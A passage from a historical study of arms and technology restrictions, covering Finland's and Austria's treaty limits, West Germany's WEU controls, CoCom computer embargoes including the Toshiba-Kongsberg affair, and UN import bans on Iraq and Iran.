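Austrians took the Finnish agreement for a successful renegotiation and concluded that the clause in their own treaty must also ban missiles of every kind, a broad interpretation that Vetschera calls "home grown". They asked the four powers to change the clause. The Western powers apparently had no objection, but the Soviet Union kept refusing. Vetschera thinks the Soviet Union had never minded the weapons themselves but did not want to alter the treaty, which also forbade union with Germany.

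By then the question had become political. The government of Bruno Kreisky, which took office in 1970, generally declined to discuss anti-tank missiles because of relations with Moscow. When Austria's defence minister told a German newspaper in January 1977 that the arms clauses were outdated, the Soviet and Yugoslav press attacked him and Kreisky disowned the idea. Vetschera dates the successful efforts to overcome the ban to 1983–1988 and says they were based on a 1985 legal study.

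Austria had thus gone without these weapons for about twenty years, although nobody stopped it when it bought them without asking permission. Vetschera's argument rests on Soviet silence, which might have ended if Austria had bought missiles in large numbers. Still, asking permission gives the other side a chance to refuse something it might otherwise have let pass.

### West Germany: free to own, not to build

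West Germany's restrictions came with an inspection agency. In October 1954, West Germany joined six other states in the Western European Union (WEU), a defence pact whose members wanted German soldiers against the Soviet Union but did not yet trust German industry. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that his country would not manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. West Germany also agreed not to build other weapons there, including long-range and guided missiles, strategic bombers, warships over 3,000 tons and submarines over 350 tons.

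These limits applied to production, so in effect they barred West Germany from getting such weapons from its own industry. As Dankward Gerhold explains in Tanner's volume, West Germany remained free to buy and possess them, and its allies could easily control what they transferred. The promise also did not cover Germans who helped foreign governments build such weapons abroad. Some later did so, in breach of German law.

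Separate procurement rules set levels for the stocks of tanks, aircraft, heavy guns and other arms held by all members' forces on the European mainland. In practice NATO's annual planning determined the levels, and they rose because NATO wanted more German forces. By 1957 the West German navy had two submarines, although the original plan had allowed none. Most of its new vessels came as military aid from the United States, Britain and France.

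The Agency for the Control of Armaments, based in Paris with a staff of 52, checked compliance with both sets of rules. Each year it sent members a questionnaire about their stocks, production and purchases, and compared the answers with national budgets, NATO figures and trade journals. Its inspectors then visited depots and factories, normally with at least five working days' notice. Between 1968 and 1973 they made about 70 inspections a year across the seven countries. Depots were fairly easy to check because inspectors could compare the records with the stock, although they only sampled the ammunition. Private factories were harder because their output changed for various commercial reasons, and the agency reached the accuracy it wanted only after visiting the same plant for several years.

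The agency had little power over a member that chose not to cooperate. A convention on the legal basis for inspections never came into force because France never ratified it. The treaty also gave the WEU's council a say over the nuclear stocks that members held on the mainland, but Gerhold notes that France ignored this rule from 1960.

Gerhold nevertheless judges that the system worked satisfactorily, mainly because West Germany wanted to show that it was complying. The inspections gave it a way to do so, which Finland never had. The WEU's council could relax the limits on conventional production if West Germany asked and NATO's supreme commander in Europe recommended it. This took a two-thirds majority, so no single state could block a change. The council eased the limits step by step and lifted the last of them in 1984. Only the Soviet Union protested. The checks on conventional stocks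 ended on 1 January 1986.

The members had motives besides security. In 1968, when the country was about to launch a nuclear-powered merchant ship, the council added a ban on nuclear propulsion for West German warships. Gerhold suspects that France may have wanted to protect its own technological lead. During the recession of the 1970s, large export orders for warships that German yards could not lawfully build went to neighbouring countries. As in the Finnish missile affair, the states with a say over the restriction also had something to sell.

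### German parts, 1987 to 1990

By the 1980s Finland's ban on German suppliers had become harder to comply with, though its wording had not changed. Uutela (2017) notes in *Operaatio Pax* that almost every helicopter, aircraft and weapons system on the market by then contained parts made in West Germany. A ban based on origin is simple to apply when one country makes the whole product, but when manufacturers in several countries share the work, it can exclude goods whose seller has no connection to the banned supplier.

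In 1987 President Mauno Koivisto permitted the import of a German civil aircraft, although Article 21 prohibited it. For the first time, Finland did not consult Britain or the Soviet Union beforehand. Uutela regards the decision as a turning point, even though one civil aircraft had no military importance, and attributes it to the easing of tension between the superpowers and between the two German states.

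The Finnish defence ministry, which wanted German weapons, proposed going further in November 1989, the month the Berlin Wall fell. A foreign ministry paper of June 1990 also cited the armed forces' interest in Japanese systems. A small group of officials worked on the plan in secret and rejected the procedure in Article 22 as too cumbersome. The government decided to inform the two main signatories without asking them for anything.

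On 21 September 1990, Finland's government declared that the 1947 peace treaty's restrictions concerning Germany had lost their meaning now that Germany was uniting and regaining full sovereignty. It said the same of the treaty's other military limits, except the ban on nuclear weapons, which it kept. The two German states and the four wartime Allies had signed their final settlement just over a week before the declaration. Finland's ambassadors had told London and Moscow of the decision on 17 September.

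Finland 100's *Important dates* records that neither Britain nor the Soviet Union opposed the move. According to Uutela, though, the British criticised how Finland had acted, and Soviet officials feared that other countries would follow. Austria did annul several clauses of its own treaty that November.

### Clause, veto or neighbour

Järvenpää concludes that Finland observed the treaty faithfully, under a rather liberal interpretation. That conclusion is generous when applied to the surplus weapons. Finland's conduct varied across the main episodes.

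| Restriction | What Finland did | Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus weapons, 1948 | Kept them | Asked for them, then let it drop | Showed no interest |
| Limit of 60 aircraft, 1951 | Had 123 by a British count | Disagreed, without an official complaint | Showed no interest |
| Missiles, 1962–63 | Asked first | Agreed, for a share of the orders | Agreed, and wanted all the surface-to-air orders |
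| Non-contact mines, 1982–83 | Asked first | Agreed and sold | Agreed and sold |
| German civil aircraft, 1987 | Imported one without asking | No consultation | No consultation |
| Military clauses except the nuclear ban, 1990 | Declared them void | Criticised the method | Did not oppose it |

The treaty's wording alone cannot have been enough to restrain Finland, which kept its surplus weapons despite some of the clearest wording in the treaty. British consent mattered to some extent, since Finland delayed the MiG purchase in 1962 to get it. But the British doubted that their veto would survive Soviet pressure, and in 1990 Finland went ahead without their consent and suffered no visible harm.

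Soviet power explains more. Hungary had much the same clauses as Finland and broke most of them because Moscow wanted it to. The Finnish government was likewise relaxed about the limits that did not interest Moscow and careful about those on Germany, which did. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, had said as early as 1945 that Finland would never start a war without a powerful ally such as Germany, so the right policy was to restrain Germany. The Soviet Union could also put pressure on Finland without relying on the peace treaty. Kansikas describes how Leonid Brezhnev invoked the 1948 treaty in 1972 when he asked Finland to postpone a trade agreement with the European Community, and Finland waited until the following year. Finland first ignored the ban on German aircraft when Soviet relations with West Germany were improving, and dropped the ban on German arms within days of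 the settlement on Germany.

The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the gain from cheating was also changing. For decades Finland could buy most of what it could afford from other suppliers, and Järvenpää thinks that money constrained its forces more than the treaty did. Admiral Jan Klenberg, the commander-in-chief in 1990, said that the clauses had not significantly hampered the armed forces. The ban began to cause difficulties in the 1980s, when German parts were everywhere. Soviet pressure was easing at the same time, and either change might have led Finland to abandon the rule.

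Finland's record on German goods is also less certain than its record on rifles or aircraft. A British attaché could count 123 aeroplanes, but he could not see whether a civil helicopter from another country had a German engine, which might have counted as a "major assembly" under Article 21. The Finnish officials who had bought the helicopter were best placed to know.

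## 1949 to 1994: computers denied to the Soviet bloc, France and India

The United States and its allies used export controls against the communist states, agreeing among themselves what their own firms could not sell them. The peace treaties of 1947 had relied on promises from the defeated countries, but export controls required the supplier states to police each other through a committee that had no treaty or inspectors.

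### How CoCom worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. It had seven members at first and fifteen by 1953, including West Germany and Japan. According to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the members probably never wrote their agreement down. They met in secret, and none was legally bound by the committee's decisions.

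American money held the group together in its early years. In 1949 US aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. Under the Battle Act of 1951, a country that sold embargoed goods could lose its aid, though no president ever carried out the threat.

The members kept one list for munitions, one for nuclear materials and one for industrial goods. They argued mostly about the industrial list, which covered civilian products with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Members could not sell the most sensitive of these without an exception. They could sell some others up to a fixed quantity, and the rest if the exporting government watched how the buyer used them. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War,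 and had shrunk to 149 by 1976.

CoCom representatives met every week to consider requests for exceptions, and a single objection was enough to block one. In 1977 they received 1,087 requests and rejected only 31. The United States objected in 30 of those cases. The number of refusals understates the effect of the veto, because a firm that expected an American objection had little reason to wait for a decision. In 1976 exporters withdrew requests worth $187 million, more than the $162 million that CoCom approved, though some of the withdrawn deals may have collapsed for commercial reasons.

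Computers made up well over half the value of the exceptions that CoCom approved in 1977. Although the United States was the strictest member, it made about half of all requests for exceptions because it led the world in computers. According to the National Academies, the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

Under American law, the Commerce Department also kept control over American goods after their sale abroad, so a French firm that wanted to resell an American computer needed an American licence. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) notes that no other member had such a rule and that some allies thought it infringed their sovereignty.

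CoCom had about a dozen permanent staff and a budget of roughly $500,000. Each member's customs service and police enforced the controls, relying heavily on paperwork. An importer's government could certify that the goods would arrive and that nobody would re-export them without its approval. A member government could go ahead with a sale that CoCom had refused by claiming a "national interest exception", but members did this only about a dozen times in thirty years. More often, a government avoided a refusal by not submitting the sale to CoCom.

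In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American manufacturer, applied to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government refused at first, then agreed because the same kind of press was available from France. French firms had sold theirs without asking CoCom, but France never admitted it. CoCom turned down the American request, so the company, like Austria with its missiles, was worse off for having asked.

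Commercial rivals did some of the policing. West German and French officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that companies watched foreign competitors for illegal sales because they did not want to lose business or help create a Soviet competitor. This vigilance is weakest when every firm in an industry is making such sales.

### The milling machines

The best-documented breach of CoCom's rules began with John Walker, a US Navy man who sold secrets to the Soviet Union and helped it learn that American forces could track its submarines by the noise of their propellers. Making quieter propellers required better machine tools. In 1980 a Soviet trading organisation approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese firm with an office in Moscow, and Wako Koeki put the organisation in touch with Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba.

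In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four milling machines for $17.4 million. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (King's College London, 2014) describes each as two storeys high, about 220 tonnes in weight and able to shape propellers nine metres across. The machines cut along nine axes at once, although CoCom prohibited sales of machines with three or more. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers and software to run them. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that the machines had two axes and were for a civilian site in Leningrad, and Kongsberg gave Norwegian officials a similar story. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four smaller propeller machines, disguised as drilling machines, for another $10.7 million.

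Japanese licensing officials did not question the application. Engineers from Japan and Norway travelled to the Soviet Union six times to install the equipment at a shipyard in Leningrad. A visitor to the declared site would have noticed that the two-storey machine was missing, but CoCom had no inspectors.

Japanese and American officials gave different accounts of how the sales were discovered. Japanese officials said that Wako Koeki's Moscow manager threatened in December 1985 to reveal the sales unless he was paid, and wrote to CoCom when he wasn't. Pentagon officials said that they had pieced the story together from clues. King's College London adds that both accounts may be true, and that one of the American clues was that Soviet submarines had become quieter. A Detroit newspaper made the affair public in April 1987, six years after the first contracts.

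| Company | Part in the sales | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine | Made the milling machines | One-year ban on trade with communist countries; president and three other executives resigned |
| Toshiba Corporation | Parent company | Chairman and president resigned |
| Kongsberg's trading company | Supplied controllers and software | Norway closed it and charged its manager |
| C. Itoh | Export broker | Three-month ban on machine-tool exports to the Soviet bloc |
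| Wako Koeki | Go-between | Official reprimand |

In March 1988, a Japanese court also convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. By then, an inquiry commissioned by Toshiba had found that the subsidiary's top management approved the sales, the Christian Science Monitor reported. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* adds that the inquiry described whistle-blowers being silenced and records being burned.

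Toshiba Machine's two sales came to about $28 million, and King's College London estimates that the ban cost the firm more than $100 million in lost exports. Under the deterrence condition, that penalty should have stopped the sales if the firm had thought its chance of being punished was above about 28%. The firm must have thought the chance was lower, or not expected such a severe ban. The Soviet Union, which had initiated the deal, kept the machines and faced no penalty.

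The military damage from the Toshiba sale is uncertain. One Pentagon official claimed that it had saved the Soviet navy seven to ten years of propeller development and would cost the United States $25–30 billion to counter. But the *Los Angeles Times* reported that US officials contradicted each other on whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the sale. *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*, also in the *Los Angeles Times*, reported that Norwegian police then found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. If so, the Toshiba sale was a small part of the trade, and most of that trade had gone unnoticed until either a disgruntled man or a set of clues led investigators to Kongsberg.

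Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for such exports from three years to five and planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway, which had only six licensing officials, promised about 50% more staff and random checks on companies. Some members of Congress wanted mandatory sanctions on the firms. The administration argued, in a paper in the CIA's archive, that stronger national controls in Japan, Norway and the other CoCom countries would do more good. The administration's influence over allied governments came from the alliance and the size of the American market, since CoCom had no power to penalise anyone.

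### Copying computers in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union acquired a great deal of Western computing technology despite the embargo. Wrubel cites press reports that the Soviet bloc's Ryad mainframes copied IBM's 360 and 370 series and that the Agat personal computer copied the Apple II. According to the same reports, Soviet agents had illegally obtained 30,000 pieces of equipment and 40,000 technical documents since the late 1970s. These figures date from a period when American officials were campaigning for tighter controls, and the number of documents is a poor measure of their value.

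IBM announced the System/360 in 1964, and the first Ryad machines, which copied it, appeared in 1972. The embargo may have lengthened that gap, because Soviet engineers had to work without IBM's help and without a reliable supply of parts. But the gap also includes the time Soviet planners took to choose a design and factories took to learn to build it. Thane Gustafson, an American specialist whom Wrubel cites, argued that Soviet industry made poor use of the advanced imports it did get. If he was right, the embargo and the planned economy both held Soviet computing back, and it is very hard to say how much each contributed.

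A Pentagon panel recommended concentrating export controls on manufacturing know-how and the key machines of a production line, because the buyer learned much less from a finished computer. By the 1980s, according to Wrubel, Soviet agents were also more interested in how Western firms built a product than in the product itself.

CoCom also had an advantage that would be hard to reproduce. The Jamestown Foundation (2023) argues that strategic trade with the communist bloc was easier to control than trade with China is now, because China is much more integrated into the world economy.

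### France and the bomb computers

Although France was a CoCom member and an American ally, the United States refused it computers to avoid helping an independent French nuclear force. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) required officials to block equipment sales that would significantly affect the timing, quality or cost of French nuclear weapons, or that would identify the United States as a major supplier.

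The policy was easier to apply to computers than to nuclear fuel. In late 1964 the United States had yet to decide on two computer sales to France and a French request for 63 kilograms of uranium-235. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President’s Special Assistant*, Rusk urged quick approval of the uranium because a 1959 agreement covered it and a refusal would look like a broken promise. No agreement between the governments covered the computers. Rusk thought that decision depended largely on whether a refusal would slow the French programme enough to justify interfering with private trade, and he was undecided.

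US Treasury Secretary Henry Fowler and the French minister Michel Debré settled the matter in an exchange of letters. The arrangement explicitly barred advanced computers for French weapons design, as Lodal and Sonnenfeldt explained to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* (1975). Fowler had cited American policy and the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but the two advisers saw little basis for the embargo in the treaty.

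The refusal did not stop France from building a hydrogen bomb. French designers worked out how in 1967 and tested one in August 1968. They evidently did the necessary calculations without the computers that Washington withheld, and some of the computers they did use were American. In 1976 Kissinger noted that the French weapons programme already had several less advanced US computers and might try to combine them if it could not get a bigger one. The embargo applied to the largest machines, so a determined laboratory could use smaller ones and take longer.

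De Gaulle's government launched Plan Calcul, a programme to create a French computer industry, in 1966. Its files include a note from that May on the problem of the "very large computer" and correspondence with the atomic energy commission, so weapons work was part of the planning. The embargo was one cause of the programme, and commercial worry about General Electric's 1964 takeover of Bull, the leading French computer maker, was another. According to *Plan Calcul* (2022), the state hoped to build an ordinary industry and ended up as its funder, entrepreneur and customer.

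Even with that industry, France still depended on American suppliers for its most powerful computers. In the mid-1970s its atomic energy commission ordered a CDC 7600 from the American company Control Data for its weapons designers. Kissinger had hinted that Washington would view the request favorably. Once again a competitor found out. IBM complained about the deal because officials had told it for years that such sales were forbidden.

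By then even the government that had imposed the embargo saw little sense in it. The Nixon administration had secretly begun helping the French nuclear programme, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, while licensing officials were still following the 1964 rule. Some officials wanted to trade the computer for French concessions on nuclear exports, but Lodal and Sonnenfeldt doubted that France would concede much for one machine. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* (1976), Kissinger recommended an exception, arguing that a refusal would offend France and might slow its programme "somewhat", but would not stop it from developing its forces. Ford marked no decision on the memorandum.

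### India's Cray

In the 1980s India asked to buy a Cray X-MP/24, a two-processor supercomputer, for weather forecasting. The United States worried that India might use it for nuclear weapons or missiles, since India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and had close ties to Moscow. The two governments agreed on a less powerful model in October 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. A minister told India's upper house, the Rajya Sabha (1987), that this model, the single-processor X-MP/14, used the same type of processor as the X-MP/24 and met the country's needs.

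The Cray computer went to a weather centre in New Delhi on strict conditions. Martin and Raghuram (1996), in *Fray over Cray*, report that it stayed under direct American security until 1994. In a press report reproduced in *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021), Cray's officials said these safeguards would prevent misuse. The title refers to another drawback for India, which waited so long that the machine was out of date before it arrived.

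In 1988 the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) to build supercomputers in India. C-DAC had its first, PARAM, ready within three years. Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) puts the investment at 370 million rupees and 300 person-years, at a time when an advanced Cray cost as much as 300 million rupees. India paid little more than the price of one imported machine for a design it could build repeatedly. By 1996 C-DAC had sold 30 PARAMs, four of them abroad.

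Indian engineers were moving toward parallel computing before the American refusal that Indian accounts often present as the direct cause of PARAM. In 1986, a government aeronautics laboratory in Bangalore had shown that many small processors working in parallel could handle its airflow calculations. PARAM used the same general approach, which suited some problems better than others because programmers had to divide the work among the processors. The refusal probably helped PARAM win money and political support.

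In 1991 the United States set a limit of 900 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) on computer exports. According to Business Standard, this forced Cray to abandon a sale to the Indian Institute of Science. The United States withdrew the limit in 1993, after computers of that speed had become commercially available. India had PARAM by then, but the commercial availability of such computers would have made the limit pointless anyway.

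### Inspection as a condition of sale

Americans guarded the Cray in New Delhi, although no international body was involved in the deal. A supplier can require monitoring because it can refuse to deliver something the buyer wants, and the buyer can decline the terms and go without. Neither side has to negotiate a treaty, and the buyer has to open only the room that holds the machine. This kind of sale avoids the problem, left unsolved by the helium refusal of 1938, of how to check a promise of civilian use after delivery.

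Supercomputers suited this arrangement because they were few, large, hard to move and dependent on the manufacturer for parts and maintenance. The US government made written security plans a regular part of its export licences, and *High Performance Computer Export*, a guide to the American rules, lists the most common safeguards. A buyer that would later want spare parts or a better machine had a reason to follow its security plan, but that reason weakened as the computer aged and other suppliers caught up.

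The security plans failed where the buyer would not admit visitors. In the mid-1990s an American interagency group voted against sending a Cray to a secret Israeli site. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* quotes a Cray official as saying the group objected because the machine "was going into a black hole". To make exports easier, Washington then raised the speed above which a computer counted as a supercomputer to 7,000 MTOPS. The Israeli machine fell below the new line, so the sale went through without a security plan, and Washington gave up its right to inspect the machine.

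A willing buyer and a safeguards plan did not always secure approval for a sale. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs* reports that Washington refused to let the American manufacturer Convex sell computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, although Convex had offered safeguards. Guards can see who uses a machine, but they would need to understand the program to tell a permitted calculation from weapons work, and a weapons laboratory is unlikely to explain its programs to foreigners.

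The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) proposed making such conditions the basis of CoCom. Members would have routinely approved sales to the former enemy if they could verify how the buyer used the goods. CoCom had little time to try this before it closed in 1994.

### What the delay was worth

A few years' delay was much more useful against the Soviet Union than against France or India. According to a White House text in the Reagan Library (1987), CoCom existed to protect the West's qualitative edge in weapons, which depended on how far ahead the West was. If Soviet engineers always built copies of computers that the West had introduced eight years earlier, they would never catch up as long as the West kept improving. The embargo therefore only had to help maintain that gap, even if Soviet engineers kept building computers.

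The calculations needed to design a nuclear weapon stay roughly the same whatever other countries are doing. Designers denied the fastest computers can run smaller ones for longer, and once ordinary computers are fast enough, the ban has little effect. The American embargo could therefore slow France's weapons work but not stop it. It did serve the other aim of the 1964 policy, which was to keep the United States from looking like a partner in the French bomb.

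The usual argument against such refusals is that the buyer will find a substitute, and PARAM is the strongest of these cases for it. Cray lost sales, and C-DAC gained experience and customers. But a critic of the Cray sale to India argued that a man's ability to make a pistol is no reason to sell him an assault rifle. A substitute that is slower or harder to program still leaves the buyer worse off, at least for a while.

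The substitutes also depended on foreign parts. The first PARAM ran on British-designed processors. Later models, according to Computerworld's *India agency offers build to order supercomputer*, used processors from the American companies Sun and IBM, and even the communications chip C-DAC designed itself was made abroad. India's way around the supercomputer ban would not have worked if the ban had covered processors, as the American AI controls of 2022 do.

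## 1990 to 2025: United Nations import bans on Iraq, Iran and North Korea

CoCom governed only its members' exports, so a buyer they refused could turn to other suppliers. A binding import ban from the UN Security Council applies to every state, so it leaves the buyer no legal supplier. The Council imposed such bans on Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and set up committees, inspectors and expert panels to monitor for breaches. Permanent members later used the veto to end some of the monitoring of Iran and North Korea.

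### Iraq: four years of imports without inspectors

UN Security Council resolution 661 of 6 August 1990 banned almost all trade with Iraq, which had invaded Kuwait four days earlier, and created a committee of all 15 Council members to run the ban. After the Gulf War, resolution 687 of April 1991 required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Paragraph 24 of that resolution kept the ban on selling arms to Iraq. UN inspectors left Iraq on 16 December 1998, just before American and British bombing, and did not resume inspections until 27 November 2002.

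The 661 Committee kept deciding what Iraq could buy throughout those four years. No other case comes as close to import control without inspection, although some inspection expertise remained. In December 1999 the Council created a new inspection body, UNMOVIC. Iraq refused to admit it, but UNMOVIC's staff in New York could read contracts and had their predecessors' files on Iraqi factories and buyers.

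Most of Iraq's lawful imports came through the oil-for-food programme, which began in December 1996. Iraq could sell oil, but buyers paid into a UN account, and the money could be spent only for approved purposes. Iraq chose its own suppliers. A supplier's government sent the contract to UN officials in New York, who checked the paperwork and passed it to the committee. If no member objected, the sale went ahead. Any member could instead place a hold, which could last indefinitely, according to MEED's *UN simplifies Iraqi sanctions regime*. The member did not have to prove that Iraq would misuse the goods. The United States placed most of the holds.

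The UN's *Weekly Update* (2002) for 2–8 March lists 2,093 contracts on hold, worth $5.27 billion. Of these, 1,436 were for humanitarian supplies and equipment, and the rest for the oil industry. That week members released 47 contracts worth $134 million and placed new holds on 37 worth $79 million. At that net rate, the backlog would have taken nearly two years to clear. For comparison, contracts approved from the start of the programme to October 2002 were worth more than $37.6 billion, according to UN figures.

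The value of the holds overstates how much they harmed Iraq, because the programme was also short of money. The UN (2002) reported at a February briefing that 699 approved applications, worth $1.6 billion, were already waiting for funds. If members had lifted every hold, the programme would have been $6.9 billion short, so Iraq could not have paid promptly for much of what the committee was holding up.

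The Council narrowed the veto on 14 May 2002 with resolution 1409. Paragraph 3 allowed states to sell Iraq any goods except arms and the items on a new Goods Review List, which still needed the committee's approval. The change took effect on 30 May. UN staff did a ten-day technical evaluation of each application, and experts from UNMOVIC and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then compared it with a 332-page checklist of civilian goods that might have military uses. The UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *Reconsideration Procedures* required the committee to review listed items before export to Iraq. A committee member could no longer delay unlisted civilian goods but could still block the listed ones, which mattered most for weapons.

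The committee saw only the contracts that governments submitted. A Swiss company, Cotecna, confirmed that oil-for-food goods had arrived at the border, but it had no authority to search other cargo. Iraq also sold oil outside the programme through Jordan, Syria and Turkey, whose governments had little reason to stop a trade they profited from. Governments knew about much of this at the time. Six months before the war, the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* (2002), a briefing for the US Congress, discussed illicit trade with Turkey and secret surcharges on oil sales.

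Iraq even raised illicit cash through contracts the committee had approved. Suppliers inflated their prices, commonly by about 10%, and paid the difference back to the Iraqi government. Committee members screened for military uses, so they had little reason to hold an overpriced shipment of food. Post-war investigators estimated Iraq's illicit income from 1990 to 2003 at roughly $11 billion.

### What governments believed and what investigators found

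In October 2002 US intelligence agencies stated in a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most also thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but the State Department's analysts disagreed. The British government had published similar claims in September.

After the invasion of March 2003, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for banned weapons. Its first head, David Kay, initially found no weapons and no evidence of continuing programmes, according to a summary by the Acronym Institute. His successor, Charles Duelfer, reported in September 2004 that Saddam Hussein had given up the weapons as a "tactical retreat" because his main aim was to end sanctions. Iraq had destroyed most of its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Duelfer also found that Saddam wanted to keep the ability to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, a finding quoted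 by the British Iraq Inquiry.

The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had evaded the ban on importing military and weapons-related goods, and its final report devotes a chapter to how Iraq did so. The report dates the recovery of Iraq's finances and procurement to 1996–98, when inspectors were still in the country. The oil-for-food programme began during that period, so money may have helped Iraq's buyers more than the inspectors' later departure did.

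Missile engines were the most serious import known to have evaded the ban. In January 2003 the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that Iraq had declared the illegal import of 380 rocket engines suitable for the Al Samoud 2, a missile that proved able to fly beyond the UN's 150-kilometre limit. Inspectors obtained that declaration within two months of returning to Iraq, and in March they supervised the destruction of many of the missiles. Reviewing contracts in New York could not have uncovered the engines, because nobody had submitted them for approval.

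Goods with civilian uses were much harder to judge. The Iraq Survey Group listed purchases that might have helped a chemical weapons programme, some of them from French companies, but could not determine whether they breached sanctions. It said that investigating such breaches was outside its remit, but it also lacked the full technical specifications and did not know whether the UN had approved the exports. The investigators could not tell lawful imports from unlawful ones by looking at what Iraq had, even though American forces occupied the country and held many of its files.

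A seizure led to one of the worst mistakes, when the American government took Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes as evidence of a nuclear programme. Officials in Jordan seized the tubes in 2001, so the embargo did keep them out of Iraq. The CIA judged that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, while specialists at the US Department of Energy thought they suited artillery rockets. The IAEA concluded before the war that the tubes were for rockets, and the post-war search supported that conclusion.

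### Did Iraq's import controls work?

Import controls probably held Iraq back. The UN account kept most of the oil revenue from Saddam, and a nuclear programme would have needed large quantities of specialised equipment that suppliers and intelligence services were watching for. But the missile engines show that Iraq could get forbidden goods when it tried hard enough, so the embargo only partly explains why it had no revived chemical or nuclear programme in 2003.

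There are several rival explanations. Inspectors had destroyed factories and equipment before 1998. American and British aircraft still patrolled large parts of the country, and Saddam had reason to think a new weapons programme would bring heavier attacks. He may also have been waiting to start again until sanctions collapsed, which looked quite likely by 2001.

Investigators found no concerted effort to restart Iraq's nuclear programme. If the committee's refusals had been the main obstacle, investigators should have found many failed attempts to buy equipment for nuclear and chemical weapons. This points more to Saddam's decision to wait than to the quality of the screening. Sanctions influenced that decision as a punishment, because ending them was his priority. He would have wanted the embargo lifted even if the committee had checked contracts carelessly.

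Outsiders could not see what the controls achieved. A complete set of contracts would have shown what Iraq bought lawfully after 1996, but governments also worried about weapons left from before 1991 and goods that entered by other routes. Iraq had destroyed many of its old weapons without inspectors present and kept poor records of the destruction, so it could not prove that they were gone. Western governments already expected Iraq to cheat, which made ambiguous purchases look like proof of cheating, as in the false-alarm calculation.

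Inspectors might have corrected the mistaken belief that Iraq had stockpiles of banned weapons, but they had little time. UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections between November 2002 and March 2003 and found no stockpiles, but the United States and Britain invaded anyway. The previous four years without inspections had made it easier for them to misjudge Iraq's weapons, but they were also unwilling to change their minds in response to the inspectors' results.

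### Iran's procurement channel

The July 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was an attempt to combine controlled imports with inspection. Iran agreed with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the agreement unanimously in resolution 2231 (UN, 2015). The arrangements took effect on 16 January 2016, when, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the required first steps.

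From then on, Iran could buy nuclear goods, and civilian goods with nuclear uses, only through a procurement channel. A state that wanted to make or permit a sale first submitted a proposal to the Council, which immediately passed it to the Joint Commission, made up of the parties to the agreement. The commission reviewed the proposal and sent the Council a recommendation (UN Security Council, 2016).

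A working group of Iran and the six powers had up to 30 working days to review each proposal. Under Annex IV of the agreement, any member could block a proposal by disapproving it. Two members could then refer it to the full commission, but the commission decided by consensus, so the objector could block it again and Iran could not force a purchase through.

Under paragraph 16 of resolution 2231, the commission's recommendation took effect unless the Security Council adopted a resolution rejecting it within five working days. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so France, for example, could block a sale in the working group and then stop the Council from overturning the refusal.

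The agreement relied on inspection to find purchases that nobody had proposed. Iran had to let the IAEA visit the places where it used items made specifically for nuclear use, and let the exporting state check how it used civilian items. The IAEA also monitored Iran's uranium and its production of centrifuges. Approved proposals served the same purpose as UNIDIR's tags, because inspectors who found a nuclear component that no approved proposal covered had grounds to suspect a breach without working out what the component was for.

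The channel saw little use in its later years. UN (2022) reported late that year that the Council had neither received nor approved any new proposals since 24 June, although it had received eight notifications of permitted nuclear activities. One likely reason is that the United States had left the agreement in 2018 and threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran. Iran may also have needed little, or bought goods secretly. The lack of proposals is consistent with all three explanations, and only inspection could help distinguish secret buying from the other two.

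That inspection largely stopped after Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reports that the IAEA withdrew all its inspectors by the end of that month. In October 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that, except at the Bushehr power plant, Iran still had not given the access needed to verify its declared nuclear material, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

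### Snapback: a veto that protected sanctions

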